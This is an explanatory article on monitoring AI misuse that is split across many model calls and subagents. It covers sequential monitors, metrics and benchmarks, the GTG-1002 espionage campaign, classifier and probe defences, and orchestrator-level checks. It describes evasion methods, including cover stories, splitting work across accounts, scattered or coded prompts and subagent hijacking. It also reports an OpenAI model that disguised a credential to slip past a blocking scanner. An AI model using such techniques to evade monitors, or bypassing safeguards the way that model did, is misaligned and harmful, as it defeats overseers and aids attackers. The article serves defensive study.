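# Detecting AI misuse that is split across many model calls

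## How misuse is split across subagents, and which calls a monitor can see

Decomposed misuse is the use of AI models to carry out a harmful task in parts that each look harmless on their own. For example, somebody who wants to break into a company's network can ask one copy of a model to list the machines on the network and another to check whether a set of passwords works. System administrators routinely make both requests. The harm lies in the combination, which a safeguard misses if it examines only one request or one conversation at a time.

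A model call is one exchange in which a language model takes in text and returns text. The provider, the company that runs the model, receives each call and can see it. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the software around it resends the earlier messages each time, and this accumulated text is the model's context. A session is one continuous conversation or run with its own context. A model becomes an agent when the software also lets it use tools to search the web, run programs or send email. An agent works in a loop, and at each step it either writes text or calls a tool and reads the result. A session's trajectory is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls and results.

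An orchestrator is a program or agent that has the whole task, divides it and hands out the parts. A subagent is a model instance that receives one part and usually little or none of the rest. The orchestrator acts as the user in the subagent's session. Plenty of legitimate software works this way, since an agent fixing one failing test doesn't need the company's product plans. A fragment is one part of a divided task as it appears in a single call or session. A campaign is all the fragments that serve one harmful goal, whichever sessions or accounts they come from.

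Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a subagent can refuse only what it recognizes as harmful, and it sees only one fragment of the task. The second safeguard is a monitor, a separate system that reads the model's traffic and can flag or block it. A stateless monitor judges each call or context on its own, while a stateful monitor also uses evidence it has kept from earlier calls.

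### Why one fragment gives a monitor nothing to flag

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the problem for a harmful goal $h$ and a sequence of requests $q_1, \ldots, q_k$:

$$\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} q_i \models h \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together are enough to accomplish $h$, but no single request is. The definition still holds if unrelated harmless requests are mixed in, because the whole set is still enough.

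The same authors also put the condition in terms of what an observer could infer. Write $m_t$ for the message at step $t$ and $\tau_{t-1}$ for everything before it. Then

$$P(h \mid m_t) \approx 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad P(h \mid \tau_{t-1}, m_t) \to 1$$

The latest message alone tells the observer almost nothing about the goal, while the message plus its history gives the goal away.

In their scheme, a monitor consists of three choices: which part of the record it reads (its view), at which messages it makes a judgment (its cadence), and how it turns what it has read into a suspicion score. It flags the first message whose score reaches a threshold $\theta$. A stateless monitor that reads single messages has only $m_t$ in its view, so it misses a campaign unless at least one fragment's score reaches $\theta$ on its own.

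Lowering the threshold $\theta$ does not help such a monitor distinguish a split campaign from ordinary use. Suppose the fragments are indistinguishable from ordinary requests, and the monitor flags one ordinary request in a thousand. If the flags are independent, the monitor has a $1 - 0.999^7$, or about 0.7%, chance of flagging a campaign of seven fragments, and the same chance of flagging an innocent person who sends seven requests. A lower $\theta$ raises both probabilities equally.

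Real fragments are often less clean than in that limiting case. Pramod and colleagues took 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had already broken into three to thirteen requests, and had a model simulate an agent's response to each request. A monitor that read only the agent's current message still caught 78% of the harmful trajectories while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. In many of these runs, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end, which a monitor could detect without any history. The 78% figure probably overstates the monitor's ability, though, because one model wrote every agent message and simulated every tool result, and nobody reworded the fragments to get past the monitor. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built an attack that deliberately conceals its purpose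 across separate accounts, and a monitor that reads one context at a time caught it only about 20% of the time.

### Recall, false positives and time to detection

These numbers are hard to interpret without their units. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor catches, where a case may be a call, a session or a campaign. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, where a case may be a request or a whole conversation. Time to detection is the number of harmful steps completed before the monitor first flags the campaign.

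In a hypothetical example, ten campaigns of eight fragments each are hidden among 1,000 harmless conversations of ten requests each. The monitor raises alerts but doesn't block anything. It flags nine fragments across six of the campaigns. It also flags 20 harmless requests, each in a different conversation.

- Recall is 60% by campaign (6 of 10) but 11% by call (9 of 80).
- The false positive rate is 2% by conversation (20 of 1,000) but 0.2% by request (20 of 10,000).

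So the same afternoon's work can be reported as either 60% recall at a 0.2% false positive rate or 11% recall at a 2% false positive rate, with no arithmetic error in either case.

Suppose that the first alerts in the six detected campaigns came after 0, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 7 completed fragments. The average time to detection is 3.3 fragments. That average leaves out the four campaigns the monitor missed, so a monitor could lower its average by missing the difficult campaigns altogether. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues use a missed campaign's full length as its time to detection. Each of the four missed campaigns then counts as 8 fragments, and the average across all ten rises to 5.2.

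Their other two measures are recall per campaign and false positives per harmless conversation. A campaign counts as caught once the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests. This rule is generous for an attack spread over many accounts, since a refusal in one account does not by itself stop the others.

Time to detection also rewards the earliest possible flag, even though a flag can come too early. Pramod and colleagues give credit only for a first flag inside the "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes with the tool call that accomplishes the goal. In one of their examples, a 72-message run, the agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and mails out stolen data at message 68. A first flag counts if it comes between messages 25 and 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user without cause,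 and one at message 71 would come after the data has gone, so neither counts.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a real campaign of this kind in November 2025. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group the company designated GTG-1002 targeted roughly thirty organizations, including technology firms, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged the group to be sponsored by the Chinese state and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

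The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or validating credentials, and gave them to Claude subagents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. Unlike a stateless monitor, the framework kept information across sessions. It recorded how far each intrusion had got and collected the results, so work could resume days later without anyone having to reconstruct earlier progress.

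Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, told the House Homeland Security Committee in December 2025 that the attackers used a network of many accounts, each with separate instances of the model working on parts of the attacks. They routed their traffic through infrastructure that hid its origin, and they lied to the model, telling it that the work was defensive security testing. Splitting the task and the cover story both helped, and Anthropic has published nothing that separates the two effects, which limits what anyone can conclude from the case about decomposition.

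Brown and colleagues describe the discovery as "stitching evidence across separate agent sessions". Anthropic's own account differs slightly, in a way that matters for designing monitors. An alarm came first, and people seem to have done most of the joining afterwards, with Claude's help in analyzing the data. The company wrote that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. Graham testified that Anthropic runs several automated systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and pattern-matching rules like those common in the security industry, and that one of these systems set off a human investigation. Over the next ten days, the investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. Anthropic has not said whether the system that raised the alarm was combining evidence from several sessions.

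The alarm came within two weeks of the first offensive activity that Anthropic could confirm. When a congressman asked why it had taken that long, Graham cited the hidden network, the small benign-looking components and the deception of the model. Two weeks is a long time for an operation this fast. Anthropic put the peak at thousands of requests, often several per second. It had first published "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later, but Lee's commentary on the hearing, *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, repeats the wrong figure. Lee mainly argues that attacks like this one move faster than defenders detect them, so defenders need AI tools that work at the same pace. He also argues that oversight has to connect related activity instead of evaluating actions in isolation, which bears directly on decomposition.

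Outside experts questioned much of Anthropic's account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collected complaints that the company had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders check a claim and search their own systems. It also quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who told a US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that hope to shape regulation to their own advantage. Graham later testified that Anthropic had taken steps to share indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies, which may help those partners but does not add to the public record.

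The other dispute is about how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points per intrusion campaign. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports doubts about that autonomy, and TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that specialists thought the claim was inflated and the human role played down. The critics may well be right, but a monitor faces much the same problem whether a program or a person divides the task. Their doubts about autonomy don't dispute that the task was split, though all the evidence that it was comes from Anthropic.

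### What the monitor can see

The accounts of this case also disagree about whether Claude itself divided the work. Anthropic wrote that the framework used Claude as the orchestration system. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025), in its letter asking the company to testify, also described Claude Code as the orchestrator and execution engine. Brown and colleagues describe an external orchestrator. Graham wrote in his testimony that the framework's "orchestration engine" gave tasks to Claude, which could fit either reading. The location of the orchestrator determines which calls a provider can examine and therefore how it can connect them.

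| What the monitor sees | How this comes about | How it can join the calls |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator and all subagents | One company runs the whole system and keeps its records | Follow the recorded handovers: merge all trajectories in order of time, or read the orchestrator's trajectory, which contains every fragment it sent |
| The subagents only | The orchestrator runs on the attacker's own computer or on another company's model | Infer the links from shared account or network details, similar content, or a common apparent purpose |
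| Some of the subagents | Other fragments go to other providers, or to models that nobody monitors | Infer links among the visible fragments; learn of the others only if another provider shares what it has seen |

When a monitor can see every call, joining the subagents' records is close to bookkeeping. Pramod and colleagues note that the merged record is a trajectory like any other, except that each internal message appears twice, once as sent and once as received. They call the orchestrator's record "the natural place to watch". If a company holds all the logs but examines each subagent's trajectory separately, its monitor is no better placed than one that reads a single message at a time.

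When a monitor cannot see the orchestrator's context, the fragments look like requests from unconnected users, and any link between them is a guess. Brown and colleagues tested their monitor under this condition, showing it the subagents' contexts but not the orchestrator's. Two strangers debugging the same open-source software will send similar requests in the same week, and a monitor that links calls by similarity will tend to link theirs by mistake. This error does not arise when the monitor can see a record of the handovers.

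Better inference cannot fully make up for partial visibility. Let $I$ be the set of fragments that the provider can see. If the fragments in $I$ are not enough together to accomplish $h$, the monitor can at best raise suspicion. For example, five requests may fit an intrusion and an honest security audit equally well, and the request that would distinguish them may have gone elsewhere. An attacker can cause this by combining models from different providers. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so its account of GTG-1002 cannot establish whether other models handled part of the work, even though it investigated the case for ten days.

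## Scoring the accumulated history of one session

A campaign that stays inside one session is the easiest kind to catch. The provider has every fragment in order and knows they came from one user, so it doesn't have to infer which calls are linked. It only needs a monitor that reads the fragments together.

### How a sequential monitor works

A sequential monitor judges the whole conversation so far, and does so again each time the conversation grows. It is usually a second language model with written instructions. When message $m_t$ arrives, three things happen:

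1. The software around the monitor adds $m_t$ to the record and gives the monitor everything from $m_1$ to $m_t$.
2. The monitor writes a short rationale and a suspicion score $\sigma_t$, for example from 1 to 10.
3. If $\sigma_t$ reaches the threshold $\theta$, the software flags the session and can block the agent's next step. Otherwise the conversation goes on and the loop repeats at $m_{t+1}$.

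A monitor that reads only the latest message runs the same loop, except that its first step receives only $m_t$. A request to log in to a company portal with the details in a certain file looks ordinary on its own. It looks very different if, a few messages earlier, the agent filled that file with passwords from employees it had deceived. A sequential monitor is stateful, so it can take those earlier messages into account, but only within its session.

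The price is a lot of rereading. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a conversation of $N$ messages with $\ell$ tokens each, a monitor that reads each message once processes $N\ell$ tokens, while one that rereads the history at every message processes

$$\ell\,(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{\ell N(N+1)}{2}$$

For a session of 30 messages of 100 tokens each, a monitor processes 3,000 tokens if it reads each message once and 46,500 if it rereads the whole history after every message. Pramod and colleagues point out that the gap is usually smaller, partly because many monitors give a score only when the agent sends a message. The gap still grows with the square of the conversation's length, so the longest sessions take the most compute to monitor.

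### What reading the history adds

Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues applied the idea to decomposed misuse in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). They also built DecomposedHarm, a dataset of harmful agent tasks split into sequences of innocuous-looking requests, with each sequence checked by people. According to Pramod and colleagues, the main findings were that monitors with the history outperformed monitors without it, that they still performed well when run on a cheap model, and that mixing unrelated harmless requests into the sequence made the harmful goal harder to recognize. Newer models have since replaced the ones Chen and colleagues tested, so the rerun by Pramod and colleagues is a better guide to current performance.

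That rerun is part of a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. Its 582 divided harmful tasks, and 583 harmless ones for comparison, come from DecomposedHarm. Gemma 4 26B simulated the agents and their tools. Pramod and colleagues also made a second version of the harmful transcripts with harmless requests inserted, and 1,644 transcripts in which the agent eventually refuses. The other 2,828 transcripts concern prompt injection, an attack in which the harmful instruction reaches the agent inside a tool result, such as an email it has opened.

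They ran 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts and compared them mainly by AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as $\theta$ varies, but there is an easier way to read the number. Give each session the highest score that any of its messages received, $S = \max_t \sigma_t$. Then draw one harmful session and one harmless session at random. The AUC is the probability that the harmful session has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

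$$\text{AUC} = P(S_{\text{harmful}} > S_{\text{harmless}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{harmful}} = S_{\text{harmless}})$$

Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The table shows six of the configurations on decomposed tasks, with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. Recall is the share of harmful sessions flagged, at thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless conversations. The last column shows the share of harmful sessions whose first flag fell inside the harm window.

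| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The action in that message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Every message so far | The intent of all the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Every message so far | The agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a separate model call picks from the history | How suspicious the quotations are | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
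| User messages and tool results so far | Whether the requests are malicious (a prompt from Chen and colleagues) | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The same, plus the agent's messages | Whether the agent's latest action is malicious (the same prompt, reworded) | 0.911 | 93.7% | 34.2% |

Eight more configurations use Chen and colleagues' prompts. Some of these list categories of harm, some include worked examples, and one has the monitor list hypotheses about the user's goal and uses the most alarming one. The four versions with worked examples were unusable at this false positive rate because they gave the top score to 10 to 31% of harmless conversations, and no threshold can separate sessions with the same score. The remaining three configurations use guard models, classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Given the accumulated conversation, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of harmful sessions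 with its built-in categories and 89% with a policy list written for the benchmark, and Qwen3Guard caught 69%.

On all nine models that ran both monitors, the one that judges the intent of the whole conversation had a higher AUC than the latest-message monitor, by 0.033 to 0.089. The history can also make up for a much weaker model. Qwen3.5 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, reached an AUC of 0.941 and a recall of 88% with the whole conversation, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached 0.935 and 90% with one message at a time. This supports Chen and colleagues' claim that the monitor can be lightweight.

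Mixing in harmless requests weakened detection only slightly. Pramod and colleagues inserted a harmless request into each gap between harmful ones with probability one half, which lengthened the average harmful transcript from about 30 messages to 42. With Gemma as the monitor, recall fell by one to five percentage points and AUC barely changed. This was a mild test, though, because most of the user's requests were still harmful and an attacker could add far more harmless ones.

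What the monitor is told to judge affects AUC much more on prompt injection than on decomposed tasks, where it makes little difference. On prompt injection, the monitor that judges the conversation's overall intent fell to an AUC of 0.52, about as good as guessing, while the one that judges the agent's latest action scored 0.985. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, even when the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction will flag the transcript whether or not the agent obeyed. Since a provider can't know in advance which attack it is facing, this is a good reason to have the monitor judge actions.

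All of these numbers come from simulated agents. The simulation made detection easier by giving Gemma the attacker's overall goal while it wrote the agent's replies, so the agent sometimes acted on that goal before the user had asked for it. A real subagent would receive only its fragment of the task. To test whether the monitor was relying on this leak, Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without showing Gemma the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 before, so the leak doesn't seem to matter much for a monitor that reads the full history. They did not repeat the test for the latest-message monitor, which depends more on the agent doing something blatant.

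Monitors can also fail unnoticed. With its default settings, Qwen3.6 27B used its whole output allowance on reasoning and never wrote a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time, which gave an AUC of exactly 0.500. With reasoning switched off, the same model and prompt had an AUC of 0.967. Nothing had crashed, so a provider without labelled test cases might have taken the low scores to mean there was no misuse.

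### Whether the flag comes at the right time

AUC uses only the highest score in each session, so it does not reflect when that score occurred. The harm window accounts for timing. In the phishing run described earlier, it opens when the agent commits to sending the deceptive email (message 25, the evidence onset $E$) and closes when the agent mails out the stolen data (message 68, the execution onset $O_{\text{exec}}$). By message 24, the agent has looked up a company's employee portal, drafted the email as a notice from the IT department (message 14) and created an account to send it from, with unrelated harmless requests in between. These steps have not yet hurt anybody. Inside the window, the agent sends the emails (message 32), saves the passwords that come back and logs in to the portal as an employee (message 51). It first announces at message 67 that it will send the company's financial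 data to the attacker. Pramod and colleagues call that message the goal onset $O$, the first commitment to the campaign's overall aim.

The window is 44 messages wide here, which is unusually generous. Its median width for decomposed tasks is 10 messages.

Judged this way, the monitors rank very differently. The monitor that scores the intent of the whole conversation has the highest AUC in the table, but it places its first flag inside the window in only one harmful session in six. Almost all of its misplaced flags come too early. Even that result overstates what a provider could expect, because Pramod and colleagues picked each monitor's threshold after seeing which one gave the best timing, and a provider has to choose beforehand. When they fixed the threshold on a separate tenth of the harmless conversations, this monitor flagged 89% of harmful sessions before the window opened, 4% inside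 it and 1% after it closed. The monitor that reads everything but judges only the latest action flagged 21% inside the window. The latest-message monitor flagged 33% inside it, probably because it has nothing to react to until the agent does something openly harmful.

Many of the early flags are reasonable, so this result doesn't show that reading the history is harmful. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three configurations. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message or profiling a private individual, which the labelling rules exclude from the window. Two fell on steps that were arguably already harmful, and only one was baseless. Another part of the problem is that the window always opens on a message from the agent, so a monitor that flags the user's request one message earlier gets no credit. When the researchers discarded every score on a non-agent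 message, the whole-conversation monitor's share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%.

A defender who wants to prevent the phishing would surely prefer a flag at message 14 to one at message 60. But companies also send fake phishing messages to their own staff as training, and a session spent drafting one looks much like the first 24 messages of the example. The harmless conversations in this benchmark are ordinary multi-step tasks, so its false positive rate does not measure how often a monitor would interrupt legitimate work that resembles an attack.

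The position of the window also depends on judgment. A language model, Claude Opus 5, chose the evidence onset in each transcript. A model from another company labelled 40 of the same transcripts and picked exactly the same message in 27. Claude found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues left those out of the recall and timing figures.

The transcripts with refusals show how strongly some monitors react to the subject of a conversation. In one set, the agent works normally until the evidence onset and then declines to continue, so the harm never happens. At thresholds that flag at most 10% of ordinary conversations, Gemma flagged 95% of these transcripts when it judged the overall intent and 47% when it judged the agent's latest action. When judging intent, it gave the refusal message an average score of 9.3 out of 10. A message declining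 to help with fraud still confirms that the conversation is about fraud. Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives, which is debatable if the purpose is to find malicious users. The user did try to commit fraud, and a provider may well want to know that even when its model refused.

### Checks that providers run on live traffic

A service with millions of users cannot flag 10% of harmless conversations, and most of these monitors could not go much lower. Pramod and colleagues tried a 2% limit on Gemma's three main configurations, for both decomposed tasks and prompt injection. In five of the six cases, no threshold met that limit. For live traffic, providers have used a cheaper and stricter approach, but it looks for a narrower range of harms.

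Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers checked the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's response with another that never saw the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers exploited this. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and had the model reassemble the question. Others got the model to answer in coded terms that meant nothing to a reader who hadn't seen the prompt. Both tricks resemble decomposed misuse on a small scale, because the harm appears only when the parts are read together.

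Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the response along with the conversation that produced it. It scores the prompt, then scores the exchange again after each batch of tokens the model writes, so it can cut off a response midway. Cunningham and colleagues paid outsiders to attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The new rate is roughly half the old one, but at the old rate they would have found only about four in 226,000 queries, so chance could account for much of the difference. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run.

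Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by using a linear probe. As a language model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Activations at one point in a conversation already depend on everything before it, so the probe can use the history without rereading it. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

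In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier built on a small Claude model. For those exchanges, a weighted sum of the two scores decides:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

During a month's trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of requests. If flags were independent, a harmless conversation of ten requests would have at most about a 0.5% chance of a flag, far below the 10% that Pramod and colleagues allowed. The comparison is not quite fair, because the system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers trying to get detailed answers to eight questions on those subjects found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The results therefore show how well the system handles disguised requests, but are little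 evidence about how it would handle campaigns in which every request is innocuous.

Google has put probes into service on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work behind them exposed a difficulty with long histories. The simplest probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens,

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations at token $j$ and $w$ the learned weights. A harmful request of 100 tokens inside a prompt of 900,000 tokens contributes one part in 9,000 to that average. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained such a probe on short prompts, and it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long ones.

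Another option is to use the highest token score instead of the average. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, because among nearly a million tokens at least one almost always scores high by accident. Kramár and colleagues selected a version that averages over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

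This solution suits a harmful request buried in a large amount of code. It looks less suited to decomposed misuse, where there may be no harmful passage to find, although activations late in a conversation can still carry information from earlier turns. The closest evidence is a test on synthetic conversations about computer security that begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of them, compared with 9% of short single attacks, and flagged 11% of similar conversations that stayed harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same conversations, missed 14% of the malicious ones and flagged 20% of the harmless ones. The malicious conversations all became explicitly malicious eventually, which makes them easier to detect than a campaign in which no fragment is explicitly malicious.

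Kramár and colleagues also combined the two methods by passing a case to Gemini 2.5 Flash when the probe was unsure, which happened about 8% of the time. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. Their probes read only the model's input. They did not test whether a probe could raise a flag partway through an agent's run, or measure time to detection, which matters a lot when an agent is already at work.

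OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and sometimes got around restrictions to reach its goal. In one case, a scanner detected a credential and blocked the model, which then disguised the credential and carried on. OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. As with decomposed misuse, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

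A misuse monitor, however, cannot respond to a flag the way OpenAI's monitor does, by pausing the session and alerting the user, who can inspect the work and let it continue. That makes sense when the user is an employee and the model is misbehaving. In a misuse campaign, the user is the attacker, and the alert would only tell them that they have been noticed. There is also little evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents and reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before and missed only minor ones, but it gave no figures for recall or false alarms.

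### A new session starts with no history

When a user opens a new session, a sequential monitor's record starts again at $m_1$, and the evidence accumulated in the old session does not carry over.

Suppose the user in the phishing example had opened a new session for each request. The agent would draft an IT notice in one session and create an email account in another. A monitor would probably still flag the session in which the agent saved other people's passwords to a file, because that is suspicious on its own. Rereading the history of the other sessions would add almost nothing, because each would contain only one request.

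Attackers can split a task across sessions without intending to avoid detection. An orchestrator normally gives each subagent a fresh context, so dividing the task more finely leaves less history in each session for a monitor to read.

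## Joining subagents' calls at the orchestrator

When an orchestrator gives every subagent a fresh session, the orchestrator's own session still contains the history a sequential monitor needs, because the orchestrator writes each fragment and receives each result. A provider that can read this session, or that records which session started which, doesn't have to guess which calls belong together.

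### What a delegation leaves on record

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, define a subagent by four items that the orchestrator fills in each time it delegates:

$$\Phi = (I, C, T, M)$$

$I$ is the instruction, which states the subtask and what counts as success. $C$ is the background context that the orchestrator selects for this subtask. $T$ is the set of tools the subagent may use, and $M$ is the model that runs it.

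The system was designed to do better on long tasks, but its design also suits monitoring. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish with an answer, so it can't search the web or run a command itself. Each delegation is a tool call with the four items as its arguments. The subagent works from $I$ and $C$ alone, then returns a short summary, any files or references, and any error messages. The orchestrator's trajectory therefore records every delegation and every result, but omits most of what the subagents did in between.

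Systems differ in how much of the overall purpose they pass down to subagents. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) splits a task into a tree of subtasks and assigns an orchestrator to each one at the lowest level. That orchestrator receives the original task and descriptions of the subtasks above its own, so its session alone would show a monitor what the work was for. The sample rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, require only that each subagent's prompt be self-contained. Under the same rules, the orchestrator should reuse a subagent that already has relevant context, so one session may hold several fragments of the task.

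The software joins the sessions by giving each one an identifier and storing with it the identifier of its parent, the session that delegated to it. The session in which the user set the task has no parent and is the root. A monitor can start from any call, follow the parent identifiers up to the root, and then collect every session under the root to form a call tree.

The tree matters most when subagents delegate to other subagents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) considers a chain in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B gives part of it to agent C. A may have no way to monitor C, and may get only a summary from B saying that the subtask is complete, with a quality score of 0.87. The root session, which belongs to A, then lacks the instruction that B wrote for C, so a monitor needs to follow the identifiers to B's session to find that fragment.

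### An example: the relief fund

Suppose a user tells an orchestrator that they are starting a small flood-relief fund and need help raising money. The fund does not exist, and the user plans to keep the donations. The orchestrator divides the work among four subagents.

| Session | Instruction | How it looks on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (root) | Help a new flood-relief fund raise money | A volunteer starting a fund |
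| 1.1 | Find the registration number of a named, long-established charity | A donor checking that a charity is genuine |
| 1.2 | Write a donation page with the name, registration number and bank details supplied | A small charity building its website |
| 1.3 | Write a short appeal that links to the page | Ordinary fundraising |
| 1.4 | Send the appeal to a list of addresses | An ordinary mailing |

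Session 1.1 contains the old charity's registration number, and session 1.2 presents the same number as the new fund's. Neither session is suspicious by itself, because 1.1 doesn't show what the number is for and 1.2 doesn't show where it came from. The tree shows both, and so does the orchestrator's record, since the number passed through the orchestrator.

A monitor could raise a flag as soon as the orchestrator delegates session 1.2, before the page exists. A flag just before session 1.4 would still prevent the fraud, but one after the emails have gone out would be late. Before session 1.2 there is little to flag, because the user gave the orchestrator a cover story. If the user had told it the truth, a monitor could have flagged the first message of the root session without any tree. Even the mismatched number could have an innocent explanation (the fund might be a branch of the old charity),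 so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove fraud.

### The argument for watching the orchestrator

Pramod and colleagues make the general argument in an appendix. Suppose agent $A_j$ delegates to agent $A_{j'}$ by sending it the text $c$. In $A_j$'s trajectory, $\tau^{(j)}$, the message goes to an outside party $L_i$. In the subagent's trajectory, $\tau^{(j')}$, the same message comes from the user $U$:

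$$(A_j, L_i, c) \in \tau^{(j)} \quad \text{is the same message as} \quad (U, A_{j'}, c) \in \tau^{(j')}$$

If an orchestrator sends each fragment to a different subagent, the fragments are spread across trajectories rather than across the messages of one session. The reason for reading all of a session's messages together then applies to reading all the trajectories together. The orchestrator's record is a shortcut because it contains every fragment in the messages the orchestrator sent.

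Nobody appears to have tested joining subagents' calls at the orchestrator to detect user misuse. Pramod and colleagues note that their results don't depend on the appendix, and every transcript in their benchmark follows a single agent. Brown and colleagues combined evidence across contexts but left out the orchestrator's context. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026) describes a monitor that reads all the agents' records together, but it is meant to catch agents pursuing a hidden task of their own.

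The espionage campaign of September 2025 doesn't settle whether joining subagents' calls at the orchestrator would expose split misuse. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Claude itself divided the work, but even if it did, Anthropic hasn't said whether any monitor was reading the orchestrator's whole record.

One weakness of this argument is that the benchmark's prompt-injection results favored judging an agent's actions, but an orchestrator like the one in AOrchestra only delegates. The tool calls that send the emails or copy the data are in the subagents' records, and their summaries to the orchestrator may omit these calls. A monitor that reads only the orchestrator's record could therefore identify the campaign's purpose but not detect when the harm begins.

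A provider could read the orchestrator's record continuously and open the subagents' records only when something in it looks wrong. If seven subagents each produced 30 messages of 100 tokens, their records would total 21,000 tokens. The orchestrator's record would contain seven instructions and seven summaries of 200 tokens each, or 2,800 tokens, so routine monitoring would cover about 13% as much text.

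### Checking the plan, the delegations or the results

A monitor with access to the tree could check the plan before any work starts, each delegation as the orchestrator sends it, or the results as they come back. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) reports test results relevant to all three, but for a different threat, in which the user and the orchestrator are honest and a malicious subagent tries to take over the plan.

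Kaer's planner, a language model, writes an ordered list of subtasks. Each entry names a subagent, the capabilities it may use and the earlier outputs it will receive. The user supplies a task policy, which lists the capabilities that the task as a whole may use. Nothing runs until the plan meets four conditions:

- Each subagent actually offers the capabilities that its subtask requires.
- The task policy permits those capabilities.
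- Each output goes only to subagents that are allowed to receive it.
- Every output except the last has a later subtask that uses it.

A gateway between the subagents and their tools then blocks any call that the accepted plan doesn't allow. It doesn't inspect the content of permitted calls.

Plans often have to change partway, which gives a malicious subagent a chance to manipulate the planner. In other systems, the subagent can report a failure in its own words and hide instructions to the planner in the report. A Kaer subagent must choose the reason for the failure from a fixed list, which includes a missing file and a refused login, and none of its own text reaches the planner. The planner can then repair the plan with seven permitted operations, such as reassigning a subtask or inserting a new one, and the revised plan must meet the same four conditions.

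Mallick and colleagues wrote 14 tasks that nobody could plan fully in advance and 14 aims for the malicious subagent. They ran each system through 820 attack trials and 70 ordinary trials. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| System | What it checks | Successful attacks | Ordinary trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One | Nothing | 533 (65%) | 91% |
| ControlValve, without its rules on instructions | Whether the choice of subagent fits a pattern derived from the task | 474 (58%) | 76% |
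| ControlValve | The same, plus whether each instruction obeys rules derived from the task | 248 (30%) | 54% |
| Kaer | The plan and every revision of it | 63 (8%) | 64% |

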